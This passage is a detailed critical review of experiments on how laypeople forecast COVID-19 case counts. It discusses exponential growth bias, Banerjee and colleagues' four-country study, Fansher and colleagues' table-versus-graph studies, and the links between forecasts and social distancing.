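The students' average α was 0.39 in the stable series and 0.70 in the unstable one. Someone who had expected 400 and then saw 500 would raise their forecast to about 439 in the stable series, where 400 was right, and to about 470 in the unstable one, where 494 was right. Katok, Hyndman and colleagues (2023), in *Replication Report for "Demand Forecasting Behavior"*, repeated these two conditions with 274 students at two American universities. The average α was 0.37 at one university and 0.29 at the other for the stable series, and 0.79 at both for the unstable one. These values are all closer to the best ones than the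 original results, but the students still adjusted too much in the stable series and too little in the unstable one.

Kremer and colleagues attribute the pattern to system neglect, an idea that also appears in Massey and Wu's *Detecting Regime Shifts*. In this explanation, people respond to the latest surprise but take too little account of the kind of series that produced it. The same pattern would appear if people started out expecting most series to be moderately unstable. Harvey and Reimers propose a similar explanation for trends.

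Daily case counts contain both temporary and lasting shocks. A laboratory reporting a backlog of tests can raise the count for a single day, while a new variant can raise it for months. If people treat case counts as the students treated demand, they will overreact to a one-day jump during a quiet period and underreact to the first high counts in a new wave.

### What each explanation predicts for an epidemic

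The table applies the three explanations to three short case series: a count that doubles each week, a cumulative count whose weekly increase halves each week, and a weekly count of new cases that halves each week. The benchmark is the next value if the pattern continues.

| Explanation | Steep growth: 100, 200, 400 (next value 800) | Slowing growth: 400, 600, 700 (next value 750) | Falling counts: 400, 200, 100 (next value 50) |
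|---|---|---|---|
| Under-adjustment | Between 400 and 800 | Between 700 and 750 | Between 50 and 100 |
| Context | About 800 if this is the only series, lower among flatter ones | About 750 if this is the only series, higher among steeper ones | About 50 if this is the only series, higher among flatter or rising ones |
| Adaptation | Below 800, especially if the counts are noisy | Above 750 if growth is slowing faster than people expect, below 750 if it is slowing less quickly | Above 50 if people expect a gentler fall, below 50 if they expect a steeper one |

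Most experiments on COVID-19 have used steeply growing series, which do little to distinguish under-adjustment from adaptation. These experiments can still test whether context is the sole cause of damping, because if it is, a person who sees only one series should make no systematic error.

The second series, in which growth slows, is more informative. A typical forecast of 780 would count against under-adjustment, because it exaggerates the remaining growth. It would not prove adaptation, because a straight line gives 800. Forecasts must also be compared with the pattern in the data, not with the later total. In the April 2020 study by Fansher and colleagues, the average forecast overshot the later total as growth slowed.

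The adaptation account allows errors in either direction when counts are falling, so it is harder to refute unless a researcher first measures what people expect. People's dislike of the disease can also make their forecasts optimistic. In *Investigating laypeople's short- and long-term forecasts of COVID-19 infection cycles*, Koo, Lee and Seifert (2025) collected public forecasts that implied a faster fall than the one under way, which optimism can explain but under-adjustment cannot.

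All of these predictions go far beyond the evidence. Harvey and Reimers showed people 50 observations, and even their steepest curve was rising by only about 4 per cent per period at the end. The early case series in COVID-19 experiments had three or five observations and could grow fivefold in a week. People may well rely more on past experience when they have so few numbers. They may also adjust too little when the correct answer is several times the last value, even if they adjust well for a gentle slope.

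Adaptation, unlike under-adjustment, predicts that forecasts should change with experience. Harvey and Reimers cite Keren's 1983 comparison of Canadians and Israelis, who saw four years of exponentially rising food prices and forecast later ones. The Israelis, who had lived through much higher inflation, damped the trend far less. The two countries differ in many ways besides inflation, so this evidence is suggestive at best. If Keren's interpretation is right, people who had lived through one steep wave of COVID-19 should have made higher forecasts at the start of the next than people who saw similar counts in March 2020.

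## Three weekly counts from four unnamed countries

In March 2020, Banerjee and colleagues recruited 334 people in 43 countries through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid online jobs, and showed them weekly COVID-19 case counts from Germany, the United States, France or Spain. Unlike the older laboratory experiments, the study used counts from a real epidemic that was still growing. The researchers withheld the countries' names, and nobody saw data from their own country, so participants could not use what they knew about a particular government or health service.

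### The task

Each participant forecast from four series, two from an early phase of the outbreaks in two countries and two from a later phase in the same countries. Some participants saw the three weekly counts as numbers and others saw them as a graph before forecasting weeks four and five. Participants read in the instructions that the country was real and that the researchers already knew the answers.

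People earned about 50 cents for taking part. On two of the four series, which the computer picked at random, they could earn another 25 cents by answering within 60 seconds and coming within 5 per cent of the actual count. Forecasting half the true count earned no more than forecasting a tenth of it, so people who doubted they could get within 5 per cent had little reason to think hard.

The instructions also didn't make clear whether the counts were new cases or running totals. They described cases recorded "in each of three successive weeks", which sounds like new cases. But the data seem to be cumulative, because Banerjee and colleagues treat a repeat of the last count as the largest possible error, which makes sense only for a total that can't fall. The ambiguity probably did little harm, because in exponential growth new cases and totals multiply by the same factor each week, so a participant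 who continued the pattern would give the same answer either way. But someone who took the counts for new cases could sensibly forecast a fall.

### Forecasts that roughly double

The table compares the median forecasts, pooled across the four countries, with the average actual counts. Banerjee and colleagues report the slope ratios, as well as the counts and forecasts for weeks four and five. The week-three counts and the weekly multipliers are calculations from those figures.

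| | Week 3 | Week 4 | Week 5 | Multiplier, week 3 to 4 | Multiplier, week 4 to 5 | Ratio of slopes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early phase, actual | about 246 | 1,540 | 9,189 | 6.3 | 6.0 | 5.91 |
| Early phase, median forecast | | 521 | 1,081 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.04 |
| Later phase, actual | about 4,180 | 17,450 | 55,934 | 4.2 | 3.2 | 2.90 |
| Later phase, median forecast | | 9,500 | 18,000 | 2.3 | 1.9 | 1.60 |

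The increase from week four to week five was 7,649 cases, 5.91 times the increase from week three to week four, so the earlier increase was about 1,294. Subtracting that from the week-four count of 1,540 gives an early week-three count of 246. As a check, the median forecasts rise by 275 from 246 to 521 and then by 560 to 1,081, and 560 divided by 275 is 2.04, the ratio that Banerjee and colleagues give. The later figures pass the same check.

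The forecasts were far too low. In the early phase, the median forecast was about a third of the actual count for week four and less than an eighth for week five. In the later phase, it was just over half for week four and about a third for week five.

In both phases, the median forecast roughly doubled each week, while the actual counts grew about sixfold a week in the early phase, and fourfold and then threefold in the later one. In the older experiments with number series, the exponent of people's forecasts was likewise too small and varied little with how fast the series was growing.

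### A weak exponential or a straight line

Forecasts that double every week grow exponentially, even if much too slowly. In the average early series, someone who forecast 521 cases for week four and then added the same increase again would have forecast 796 for week five. Multiplying by the same factor again would have given about 1,100, very close to the median forecast of 1,081. In the later phase, the two methods give about 14,800 and 21,600, and the median forecast of 18,000 is roughly midway between them.

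Participants could not have reached these forecasts by extending the last weekly increase in a straight line either. That increase can't be larger than the last count, so a straight line can at most double the count in the first week and triple it in the second. Starting from 246, the limits are 492 and 738. The later medians are also above the limits for a straight line.

These calculations are rough because they compare the median of forecasts for four different series with the average of four actual counts. They also describe a curve through the group's medians, which may not match any one person's pair of forecasts. But the figures for individual countries in an earlier version of the study, *Exponential-Growth Prediction Bias and Compliance with Safety Measures* (2020), suggest the same conclusion.

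| Ratio of slopes | Early phase, actual | Early phase, forecast | Later phase, actual | Later phase, forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 8.30 | 2.38 | 2.01 | 2.03 |
| United States | 10.32 | 3.22 | 7.30 | 1.86 |
| France | 3.40 | 2.00 | 2.33 | 1.74 |
| Spain | 6.57 | 2.13 | 2.52 | 1.68 |

All eight forecast ratios are well above 1, the value for a straight line. In the early phase, the countries' forecast ratios are in the same order as their actual ratios but vary much less. In the later phase, people's forecasts curved only slightly more for the United States than for France, but the American count then curved three times as much as the French one.

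For the later German series, the typical forecast had almost exactly the right curvature but was too low. Banerjee and colleagues write that the forecast and actual ratios differed significantly in all but one of the eight cases, but their table shows two exceptions, the later German and French series.

Banerjee and colleagues also tested directly whether participants forecast along a straight line. They rejected the hypothesis that participants had extended the line that best fits the three counts, and in the earlier version they also rejected a line from the last count. However, the median forecasts were significantly closer to the best-fitting line than to the actual curve.

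That does not show that people extrapolated linearly, because the distance between two curves depends mostly on their height. If the three counts in the average early series never fall, their best-fitting line gives between 246 and 410 cases in week four and between 246 and 533 in week five. The median forecasts are less than 900 cases from any such line and more than 8,000 from the actual counts. Doubling the last count every week would also give forecasts much closer to the line than to the actual counts, even though doubling is exponential. The ratio of slopes is a better guide to shape, and it fits a weak exponential better than a straight line.

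### Reasons for caution

Some of the shortfall was reasonable. Banerjee and colleagues chose countries that the virus had already hit hard by 21 March, but participants knew only that each country was real. Someone who saw about 250 cases had to consider that the outbreak might be one that had slowed. In late March, cases were rising by about 19 per cent a day in the United States and Spain but by only 1 per cent in South Korea, which had more than 9,000, according to Johns Hopkins University figures passed on by the American Council on Germany. A good forecast for a country drawn from the whole world would have been lower than the actual counts in these four. Some of the measured error therefore comes from the choice of countries, but it's hard to say how much.

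In *Exponential Growth Bias in the Prediction of COVID-19 Spread and Economic Expectation*, Banerjee and Majumdar report a follow-up experiment that partly tests whether people were discounting the numbers because of what they knew about epidemics. They recruited 700 people in India through Mechanical Turk and randomly assigned them to six groups. Most groups saw three American counts from March 2020 (338, 1,312 and 4,661), taken five days apart and again without the country's name. They had to forecast the count 25 days after the last one. The actual count was 556,676.

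One group saw numbers with no mention of a disease. The numbers followed the formula 350 × 2.87^(*t* − 1), which gives 350, 1,005 and 2,883 for the first three values and ends up near the real American total. This group's forecasts did not differ significantly from those of people who made the same number of forecasts from the COVID-19 counts. Banerjee and Majumdar conclude that the low forecasts come from misjudging exponential growth and not from other causes, such as confidence that somebody would find a vaccine.

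The comparison is flawed because the two series matched better at the end than at the beginning. The American counts grew faster at first, and if they had kept multiplying by 3.55, as they did in the last step shown, they would have reached about 2.6 million. People who saw the American counts had a higher last value and a steeper trend, but their forecasts were not reliably higher, so they may have expected some slowdown after all.

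The same experiment tested whether people forecast better in small steps. When they forecast only the final count, the mean was 33,325, about 6 per cent of the real total. When they forecast every five days up to that date, the mean final forecast was 118,844. Someone would reach that figure by multiplying the previous count by about 1.9 at each step, which is again close to doubling, although means are less reliable than medians here.

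Two other groups also forecast step by step, but saw the actual count and their error after each forecast. Their mean forecasts for the final date were close to 500,000, and Banerjee and Majumdar report that feedback had eliminated the bias. Much of this improvement arose because, by the last step, these participants knew the actual count from five days earlier and had only five days of growth left to forecast. When Banerjee and Majumdar averaged the errors over the separate steps, the forecasts were still too low, though by less than without feedback. Another group received a range from a statistical model before each forecast, with similar results.

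### What a bias of 0.42 means

In the first experiment, Banerjee and colleagues define bias as a share of the increase in cases, but the values they report use the natural logarithms of the counts. If *N*₃ and *N*₄ are the actual counts in weeks three and four, and *P*₄ is the forecast for week four, the bias is

(ln *N*₄ − ln *P*₄) / (ln *N*₄ − ln *N*₃).

In both versions, a perfect forecast scores 0 and a repeat of the last count scores 1, but the scores for forecasts in between can differ a lot. The median early forecast of 521 covers only 21 per cent of the increase from 246 to 1,540 cases, for a bias of 0.79. On a logarithmic scale, it covers 41 per cent, for a bias of 0.59.

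The median bias across all participants and series was 0.42 for week four and 0.46 for week five. Banerjee and colleagues describe the first figure as 42 per cent under-prediction, but the percentage by which a forecast falls below the actual count depends on how fast the epidemic is growing. With a bias of 0.42, a forecast is 25 per cent too low if the count doubles and 53 per cent too low if it grows sixfold.

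This also means that the same forecasting habit can produce a larger or smaller bias depending on the series. A person who always doubles the last count has no bias when the epidemic doubles, a bias of 0.5 when it grows fourfold and 0.61 when it grows sixfold. The bias calculated from the pooled medians is about 0.59 in the early phase and 0.43 in the later one, but this drop may only reflect slower growth in the later outbreaks.

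The small increase from 0.42 to 0.46 was statistically significant and is consistent with forecasts that curved upwards slightly less than a true exponential. When an epidemic grows at a steady rate, a person who keeps multiplying by the same number, however small, has the same logarithmic bias at every horizon, while a person who adds a constant number of cases has a bias that increases with the horizon. Real growth was not perfectly steady, so this is only supporting evidence.

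Men and women did equally well. People with a university degree had a larger bias than those without one, which Banerjee and colleagues do not explain.

### Numbers against a graph

The experiment randomly assigned participants to see either numbers or a graph, so it can show that the display affected their forecasts. The bias for week four was about 0.47 with a graph and 0.35 with numbers, and for week five it was 0.51 and 0.40. If an outbreak grew sixfold in a week, the week-four biases would mean forecasting 2.6-fold growth from a graph and 3.2-fold growth from numbers.

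The advantage of numbers was slightly larger after Banerjee and colleagues adjusted for characteristics such as age, education and income. They found it in both phases of the outbreaks and saw no sign that it depended on age or education. Fansher and colleagues also found an advantage for tables, using American counts. Banerjee and colleagues recommend publishing raw numbers alongside "flatten the curve" graphics. That seems sensible, but people who saw numbers still missed about a third of the growth, measured on a logarithmic scale.

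### Larger errors where there were more cases

Banerjee and colleagues recruited roughly equal numbers of people from three groups of countries, grouped by how many cases each country had reported by 21 March. They thought people who had watched an outbreak grow at home might understand the process better, but these people understood it less well.

| Cases in participant's country by 21 March 2020 | Participants | Median bias, week 4 | Median bias, week 5 |
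|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 100 | 121 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 100 to 999 | 108 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| 1,000 or more | 105 | 0.57 | 0.56 |

The difference between the top and bottom rows remained after adjusting for personal characteristics and the number of cases in the country. The middle group did not differ reliably from the group with the fewest cases, and it differed from the group with the most on only some measures.

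This result fits poorly with the adaptation account, which predicts higher forecasts from people who have lived through steep growth. But the participants had seen only the first weeks of a wave, and they were not randomly assigned to countries, so people who do small online jobs in the United States may differ in many other ways from those who do them in Bangladesh.

In the published version, Banerjee and colleagues suggest that people in badly hit countries had grown tired of being careful and stopped paying attention. Their evidence is that these participants were less accurate about the current number of cases in their own country. Fatigue seems an unlikely explanation, because in March 2020 most of them had been taking precautions for no more than a few weeks. The earlier version instead mentions hope, optimism and messages that the end was near. Alternatively, people who had just seen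 their own government close schools and shops may have expected other governments to do the same and lowered their forecasts.

Banerjee and colleagues list the Netherlands as an example of a country with fewer than 100 cases on 21 March, but it had nearly 10,000 a week later. Either the example is a mistake or some participants were in the wrong group.

### Forecasts for people's own countries

Participants also estimated how many people in their own country had tested positive so far and how many would have a week later. They were not paid for accuracy. Most knew the current figure well, with a median error close to zero, but their forecasts were too low.

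Banerjee and colleagues report this as a 49 per cent under-prediction, but the median forecast was about 39 per cent below the actual count. Their figure of 0.49 is the logarithm of the actual count minus the logarithm of the forecast, which they did not divide by growth as they did for the unnamed countries. A typical answer differed from the median by a factor of six.

The median forecast was about right in countries with fewer than 100 cases, 36 per cent too low in the middle group and 62 per cent too low in the countries with the most cases. This measure doesn't adjust for how fast each outbreak was growing, so the same forecasting habit would produce a bigger error in a faster outbreak, which could explain some of the difference between the groups.

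These forecasts are useful mainly because people could draw on everything they knew about their own country, including restrictions that were about to begin. Even with this extra knowledge, the median forecast was too low.

### The link with precautions

Banerjee and colleagues wanted to know whether people who underestimate an epidemic also take fewer precautions. They asked participants how well seven statements described their past week, including statements about staying at home, keeping a metre away from others, washing their hands often and wearing a mask. They combined the answers into an index of compliance and tested whether it was related to the bias in each person's forecasts.

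People with a larger bias reported slightly less compliance. After adjustment for personal characteristics, people who repeated the last count were estimated to score 0.38 lower on the index than people who forecast perfectly, a gap of less than a quarter of a standard deviation. The result was significant at the 10 per cent level but not at the usual 5 per cent. On its own, the bias accounted for less than 1 per cent of the variation in compliance.

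People with a larger bias were less likely to stay at home, avoid gatherings and minimise contact, but more likely to wear masks. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that people who went out more may have needed masks for public transport and public places. People with a larger bias were also more tolerant of others breaking the rules and more satisfied with the government's response. These two links were somewhat clearer than those with behaviour but still weak, each accounting for about 1 to 2 per cent of the differences between people.

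In the abstract of the published paper, Banerjee and colleagues call such biases "severe impediments to effective policy action", which is much stronger than these results can support. Elsewhere they are more careful, noting that the sample was not representative, that participants reported their own behaviour, and that the study was not designed to show whether low forecasts cause carelessness. The study also cannot show that publishing numbers instead of graphs would make people more careful, because participants reported their precautions for the week before they saw either.

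## Five weekly US counts in a table, a graph or text

Fansher and colleagues recruited Americans on Mechanical Turk and told them that the counts were American, whereas participants in the four-country experiment did not know which country's epidemic they were forecasting. They ran the experiment in late March 2020 and again on 7 April, and later repeated both versions with the country disguised. The average forecasts were too low in March. In April they were too low for three days ahead but too high for later dates.

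### A news story with five totals

Participants read a made-up news story that gave the five weekly totals of confirmed cases and deaths. Depending on the group, the totals appeared in a table, a line graph or the story's text. All participants also rated, from 0 to 100, how confident they were in each of their three-, six- and nine-day forecasts.

Participants earned a dollar regardless of their answers. In *Visualizing a Pandemic*, Adkins (2023) acknowledges that they might have forecast better if they had been paid for accuracy. (Madison Adkins, formerly Fansher, is the study's first author, and her dissertation contains many of its supplementary results.) Participants also forecast deaths and the "actual" number of cases, including cases not confirmed by a test. Adkins reports much the same pattern for both, although nobody knows how many actual cases there were.

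The March totals ended at 96,968 and were still growing about fivefold a week. The April totals were 1,301, 9,197, 68,211, 215,003 and 393,782. They grew by factors of 7.1, 7.4, 3.2 and 1.8 (the last over six days instead of seven), so anyone who compared neighbouring totals could see that growth was slowing.

### A straight line in March and a curve in April

The table compares the mean forecasts with the actual totals and with two simple extrapolations from the last two totals shown. The last column gives the increase in each three-day period, starting from the last of those totals.

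| Thousands of cases | 3 days | 6 days | 9 days | Successive increases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March, mean forecast | 141 | 207 | 270 | 44, 66, 63 |
| March, actual | 166 | 248 | 341 | 69, 82, 93 |
| March, straight line from the last step | 130 | 163 | 197 | 33, 33, 33 |
| March, growth rate of the last step | 193 | 386 | 769 | 96, 192, 384 |
| April, mean forecast | 476 | 602 | 752 | 82, 126, 150 |
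| April, actual | 506 | 591 | 678 | 112, 85, 87 |
| April, straight line from the last step | 483 | 573 | 662 | 89, 89, 89 |
| April, growth rate of the last step | 533 | 721 | 976 | 139, 188, 255 |

In March, the average forecast rose by 66,000 and then by 63,000, almost a straight line, while the real increases kept getting larger. But this line is about twice as steep as the last weekly increase. An epidemic growing fivefold a week would have been adding about 22,000 cases a day by 27 March, or 67,000 in three days, close to the forecast increases. After a cautious first forecast, the average participant therefore seems to have judged the current pace quite well and assumed it would continue.

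In April, the average forecast grew almost exponentially, by a factor of about 1.25 from each of the three forecast dates to the next, while the real total rose in a nearly straight line. Assuming that the total would keep rising at its most recent rate would have given forecasts within 5 per cent of the real figure on all three dates.

The April forecasts are therefore an over-reaction relative to the outcome, but an under-reaction relative to the latest growth rate, which would have brought the total to 976,000. The actual nine-day total was 44 per cent of the total projected from the latest growth rate in March and 69 per cent in April. The average forecast was 35 per cent of that projection in March and 77 per cent in April. People allowed for a slowdown both times, slightly too much in March and slightly too little in April.

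Fansher and colleagues conclude that people underestimate when the exponent is large and overestimate when it is small. That conclusion holds here only if the forecasts are compared with the actual counts.

Errors against a fitted exponential curve averaged about 52 per cent in March and 30 per cent in April, and rose steadily with the forecast horizon. For the three dates forecast, Adkins gives errors of 37, 54 and 67 per cent in March and 20, 31 and 41 per cent in April. The March errors are informative because an exponential fits those totals very well and the forecasts fell further below it with each date.

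The April figures are harder to interpret because forecasts were scored against an exponential curve, and the actual totals had already begun to depart from one. People who noticed this and adjusted their forecasts were therefore scored as less accurate. A forecast that exactly matched the real total on 16 April would have had an error of more than 30 per cent.

### The typical forecast in April

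The April overshoot appears in the mean forecasts but not in the typical participant's. Fansher and colleagues estimate that 83 per cent of participants forecast too few cases for 10 April, 54 per cent for 13 April and 51 per cent for 16 April. The median forecasts for the last two dates must therefore have been close to the actual totals. In March the corresponding shares were 83, 77 and 78 per cent, so the typical participant guessed too low for all three dates.

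A minority of very high answers raised the April means and may largely explain the accelerating curve. About half of the participants began to overestimate, some of them by a lot, so Fansher and colleagues' statement that "Americans began to overestimate" is too broad.

### The same totals from a hypothetical country

The two studies were eleven days apart, and Americans kept reading about exponential growth in that time. Perhaps they had learned to expect it, even in series that weren't exponential. Fansher and colleagues mention an experiment by Ebersbach and colleagues (2008) in which children who had just extended an exponential series then overestimated a linear one.

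Fansher and colleagues ran a third study, after the forecast dates had passed, to distinguish this explanation from an effect of the data's shape. They randomly gave 803 people either the March or the April totals, in a table or a graph, and attributed them to a "hypothetical country". This made participants less likely to look up the answers or think about American lockdowns. If the public had become more alarmed, people should now have overestimated from both series.

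Participants who saw the March totals gave mean forecasts of 161,000 and 233,000 for the first two dates, again below the actual 166,000 and 248,000, and about 70 per cent of them guessed too low nine days ahead. Those who saw the April totals gave mean forecasts of 479,000, 619,000 and 783,000, which again started too low and ended too high. Because all participants took part under the same conditions and were randomly assigned to a series, the difference between the two patterns must come from the series.

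This is the strongest part of the work, but it doesn't rule out some learning. Forecasts from the March totals were 13 to 14 per cent higher than they had been in March, a gap more than twice its standard error. Experience could have raised the forecasts, but so could the switch to an imaginary country, where nobody had reason to expect a particular governor to close the schools.

The study also can't show which feature of the series matters, because the April totals were larger than the March ones, grew more slowly and were visibly decelerating. Fansher and colleagues describe the difference as one of linearity, since a straight line explains 84 per cent of the variation in the April totals but only 54 per cent in the March ones. A test with two series growing exponentially at constant rates, one fast and one slow, would have separated the effect of growth rate from that of deceleration.

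For the April totals, Fansher and colleagues report that 65 per cent of people forecast too few cases six days ahead and 47 per cent did so nine days ahead. Both figures need correcting because they lie outside the 95 per cent intervals printed beside them. The intervals suggest that the true shares are nearer to half.

### Weekly totals and three-day forecasts

Fansher and colleagues considered whether people had missed the switch from weekly totals to three-day forecasts. They decided people hadn't, because treating each forecast as a week ahead should have led to overestimates in both studies.

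That argument works only for people who extrapolate exponentially. Someone who extended the March totals in a straight line, but mistakenly added a full week's increase for each forecast date, would have answered 175,000, 252,000 and 330,000, all very close to the actual counts. With the April totals, the same mistake gives 573,000, 751,000 and 930,000, all much too high.

So this mistake could contribute to the pattern that Fansher and colleagues attribute to the shape of the data. If everyone extended the last step in a straight line, and half of them forgot to convert weeks into three-day periods, their average forecasts from the March totals would be 152,000, 208,000 and 263,000, against observed means of 141,000, 207,000 and 270,000. From the April totals, they would be 528,000, 662,000 and 796,000, which are 6 to 11 per cent above the observed means but have the same late overshoot.

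There is no direct evidence that people did this, and many other mixtures would fit about as well. But because a mixture could produce the accelerating April means, those means are weak evidence that anyone was thinking exponentially. Asking for forecasts seven and fourteen days ahead would have avoided the problem.

### Who was left out

The rule against forecasting a fall in the running total removed far more people than any other. Some of the 400 who broke it in March also failed another check. Adkins reports that, after the researchers had dropped minors and anyone without a valid American postcode, the rule removed 337 of 1,129 people in March, 323 of 1,139 in April and 289 of 760 in the third study. The published analyses include 770, 802 and 442 people respectively, so the third study lost almost half its recruits.

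In December 2020, Adkins tested how well people understand cumulative counts with 999 new participants. They saw charts of daily cases and had to pick the matching cumulative curve. She found that people often misunderstood the relationship, and that about eight minutes of video improved their understanding. (One clip points out that a person who stops getting tattoos doesn't end up with fewer of them.)

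This confusion is clearly common, but it probably doesn't explain all the rejected forecasts. Most were very small, often in single digits, at a time when the United States was adding more than 20,000 cases a day. Someone who thought the question was about new cases should still have answered in the tens of thousands. Some people may have been answering in thousands, or about their own town, or without much thought.

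The rule removes only low answers. If everyone it excluded is counted as having forecast too few cases, the share who were too low nine days ahead in April rises from 51 to about 65 per cent. Some of the excluded answers may have been serious forecasts, though not the single-digit ones.

The upper cut-off, ten times the last total, removed 79 of the remaining 2,322 forecasts in March and 12 of 2,409 in April. The March mean depends heavily on this cut-off, because a single forecast of 40 million, averaged over 774 people, adds about 52,000 to it. A few such answers would have turned the average underestimate into an overestimate. Most people's forecasts were too low with or without the cut-off.

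Adkins tested whether the comparison between tables and graphs depended on her exclusion rules. She tried many combinations of the attention, effort and outlier rules, and raised the cut-off for high answers in steps from ten to twenty times the last total. The results hardly changed. However, she applied the rule against falling forecasts in every version, so she did not test the effect of the most important exclusion.

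That rule was also missing from the preregistration, the public plan that researchers file before collecting data, because nobody had expected such answers. Fansher and colleagues also left the text group out of their main model, although they had planned to include it, and replaced the planned bell-shaped distribution of forecasts with one that allows for a long upper tail. The second change is sensible given the data. They call the results of the first two studies exploratory.

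Each person made three forecasts, and someone who forecasts high for the first date will usually forecast high for the third. The original plan accounted for this, but the researchers decided that three answers per person were too few to estimate individual differences, and modeled differences between states instead. Their model therefore treats one person's three answers much like answers from three people, which could make the stated uncertainty about differences between groups too small by a factor of up to 1.7 (the square root of three).

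### Tables against graphs

Fansher and colleagues expected the text group to do worst in March because it had no display to work from. Here are the group means, again in thousands.

| Date forecast | Text | Table | Graph | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 March | 145 | 141 | 142 | 166 |
| 2 April | 220 | 218 | 195 | 248 |
| 5 April | 278 | 281 | 263 | 341 |
| 10 April | 476 | 467 | 487 | 506 |
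| 13 April | 618 | 588 | 625 | 591 |
| 16 April | 796 | 718 | 807 | 678 |

In March, people who saw a table forecast about 7 per cent more cases on average than people who saw a graph. In April, they forecast about 8 per cent fewer. Both differences made their forecasts more accurate overall. In the third study, tables again raised forecasts from the March totals (by 28,000) and lowered forecasts from the April totals (by 20,000). Individual errors, measured as a percentage of the actual total, were also smaller with tables, so the advantage doesn't come only from errors cancelling out in the group mean.

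The advantage does not hold at every horizon. For forecasts three days ahead, the table and graph groups were about equally accurate in March, and the graph group was clearly more accurate in April. The advantage is also less certain in March than it looks, because correcting for repeated answers could widen the margin of error enough to include no difference. The April difference would probably remain after that correction.

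The benefit of tables is harder to explain. Fansher and colleagues suggest that readers notice the totals gaining roughly one digit a week and add a digit for each forecast, but this can't be the main reason. Adding a digit means multiplying by about ten, so by the second forecast these readers would be far over the cut-off and excluded from the analysis. The last step in both series also adds no digit, and in April the table group gave lower forecasts than the graph group.

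The text group's forecasts are hard to explain by the effect of seeing exact numbers. Its members saw the same numbers as the table group and made almost the same forecasts in March, but in April their forecasts were close to those of the graph group. A table may make it easier to compare neighbouring totals, so that readers notice both how steep growth still was in March and how much it had slowed by April. This would fit the results, but nobody has tested it.

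The graphs may also have been unusually unhelpful. The vertical axis ended just above the last point, at 100,000 in March and 400,000 in April, so every later total was too high to fit on the chart. Fansher and colleagues propose leaving blank space so that people can picture the curve continuing, and Adkins proposes letting people draw it. All the graphs used linear axes. *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* explores whether a logarithmic axis makes the task easier.

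Earlier research on other kinds of data did not clearly favor tables. Fansher and colleagues cite a 1984 review by DeSanctis in which tables did better in 12 studies, graphs did better in seven, and the display made no difference in ten. In forecasting, Harvey and Bolger (1996) found graphs better for series with a trend. For steeply growing series, though, the results mostly favor numbers. Participants did better with them in studies by Wagenaar and Sagaria and by Banerjee and colleagues.

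### Confidence

People who saw graphs were slightly more confident. In March their average rating on the 100-point scale was 58.0 for the nearest date and 46.0 for the furthest, compared with 55.5 and 41.0 in the table group. The average difference was 3.6 points in March and 2.5 points in April. The forecast horizon had a larger effect, with each extra three days lowering confidence by about six or seven points.

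Fansher and colleagues describe this as false confidence caused by graphs. The third study supports them only for the April totals, where the graph group was again more confident, by 4.4 points. With the March totals, the table group was more confident, by 3.6 points. In the abstract, they nevertheless write that they "consistently" found more accurate forecasts with tables, "yet" more confidence with graphs. The claim about accuracy describes all three studies fairly well, but the claim about confidence leaves out the March reversal.

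A difference of three or four points would not matter much to a newspaper choosing how to present case counts. The ratings also don't show that anyone was overconfident in absolute terms, because a rating of 50 has no agreed meaning. Unlike a stated probability, it can't be compared with how often the forecasts were right. Asking people for a range that should contain the true total nine times out of ten would have tested overconfidence better.

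### Forecasting a second time

About half of the April participants (580 of 1,180) had also taken part in March, and they saw the same kind of display both times. Their errors, as a percentage of the actual total, roughly halved.

Most of that improvement would have happened without any learning, because the epidemic was growing more slowly. Someone who repeated the last total on every date would have had an average error of 58 per cent in March and 32 per cent in April, nearly as large an improvement.

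The better test compares the improvement among returning participants with the difference between people who took part only in March and those who took part only in April. Returning participants improved more, by about 10 per cent, but the 95 per cent interval just includes no difference. The gain seems to have been greater among people who saw graphs. However, the published estimate for this result is −0.10 and its interval runs from −0.56 to −0.10, so at least one of those numbers is probably wrong.

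Even a real gain would be difficult to interpret. The returning participants chose to come back, and people who enjoy forecasting an epidemic may also follow news about it. Those who watched the American total climb over the eleven days would have learned roughly how their first forecasts had turned out.

### Forecasts and social distancing

After forecasting, participants rated how successfully they had isolated themselves and how successfully they would do so in the coming week. They also estimated how long it would be before social distancing could stop. Fansher and colleagues compared these answers with the forecasts using Kendall's τ, which measures how often two rankings agree. It is 1 if, in every pair of participants, the one with the higher forecast also gave the higher answer, and 0 if forecasts and answers are unrelated.

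| Forecasts compared with | March | April |
|---|---|---|
| Expected length of distancing | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Isolation so far | 0.09 | −0.01 |
| Isolation in the coming week | 0.06 | 0.01 |

Even the largest of these correlations, a τ of 0.15, is weak. Ignoring ties, it means that in a randomly chosen pair of participants, the one who forecast more cases would also expect distancing to last longer about 57 or 58 per cent of the time. How long people expect distancing to last also isn't a measure of their behaviour. Anyone who expects more cases has reason to expect longer restrictions, whether or not they stay at home.

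The links with isolation appeared only in March. Among the 399 people who gave usable answers in both studies, forecasts were again related to isolation in March but not in April. Fansher and colleagues take this as evidence against the idea that cautious people both forecast more cases and isolate more, since a personality trait should have had the same effect in April.

Stay-at-home orders are another possible explanation. As more states imposed them, careful and careless people alike had to stay at home, which would weaken the link between forecasts and isolation whether it came from personality or from an understanding of exponential growth. In the third study, which used an imaginary country, forecasts had no reliable relationship with isolation.

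Correlations this small can't show that better forecasts would make people more careful. An experiment that changes people's understanding can give better evidence. Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020) report that correcting people's misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increased their support for social distancing, though people who support distancing may not practise it.

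## Forecasts from a stated growth rate or doubling time

Lammers, Crusius and Gast corrected people's view of the epidemic partly by telling them that American cases were doubling every three days. People given a growth rate don't have to work it out from a row of counts, but they still have to compound, applying the rate repeatedly to a number that keeps getting larger. If their forecasts are too low, they either compounded incorrectly or decided that the growth wouldn't last. The second explanation is less likely when the disease is invented.

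### 974 cases after 30 days

In *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, Schonger and Sele (2020) asked 459 people, nearly all students at Swiss universities, about an imaginary country with 974 cases of an infectious disease. The experiment ran online on 25 and 26 March 2020, when Switzerland had closed its schools and non-essential shops. The most common subjects were law, medicine and architecture, and Schonger and Sele excluded students of fields such as mathematics and physics. They told participants not to use a calculator and paid everyone 10 Swiss francs regardless of their answers.

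One group learned that the number of infected people was growing by 9 per cent a day and had to say how many there would be in 30 days. From a starting count of 974, the correct answer is 974 × 1.09^30, or about 12,900, but the median answer was 5,000. Adding 9 per cent of the original 974 every day, or about 88 cases, would give only 3,600.

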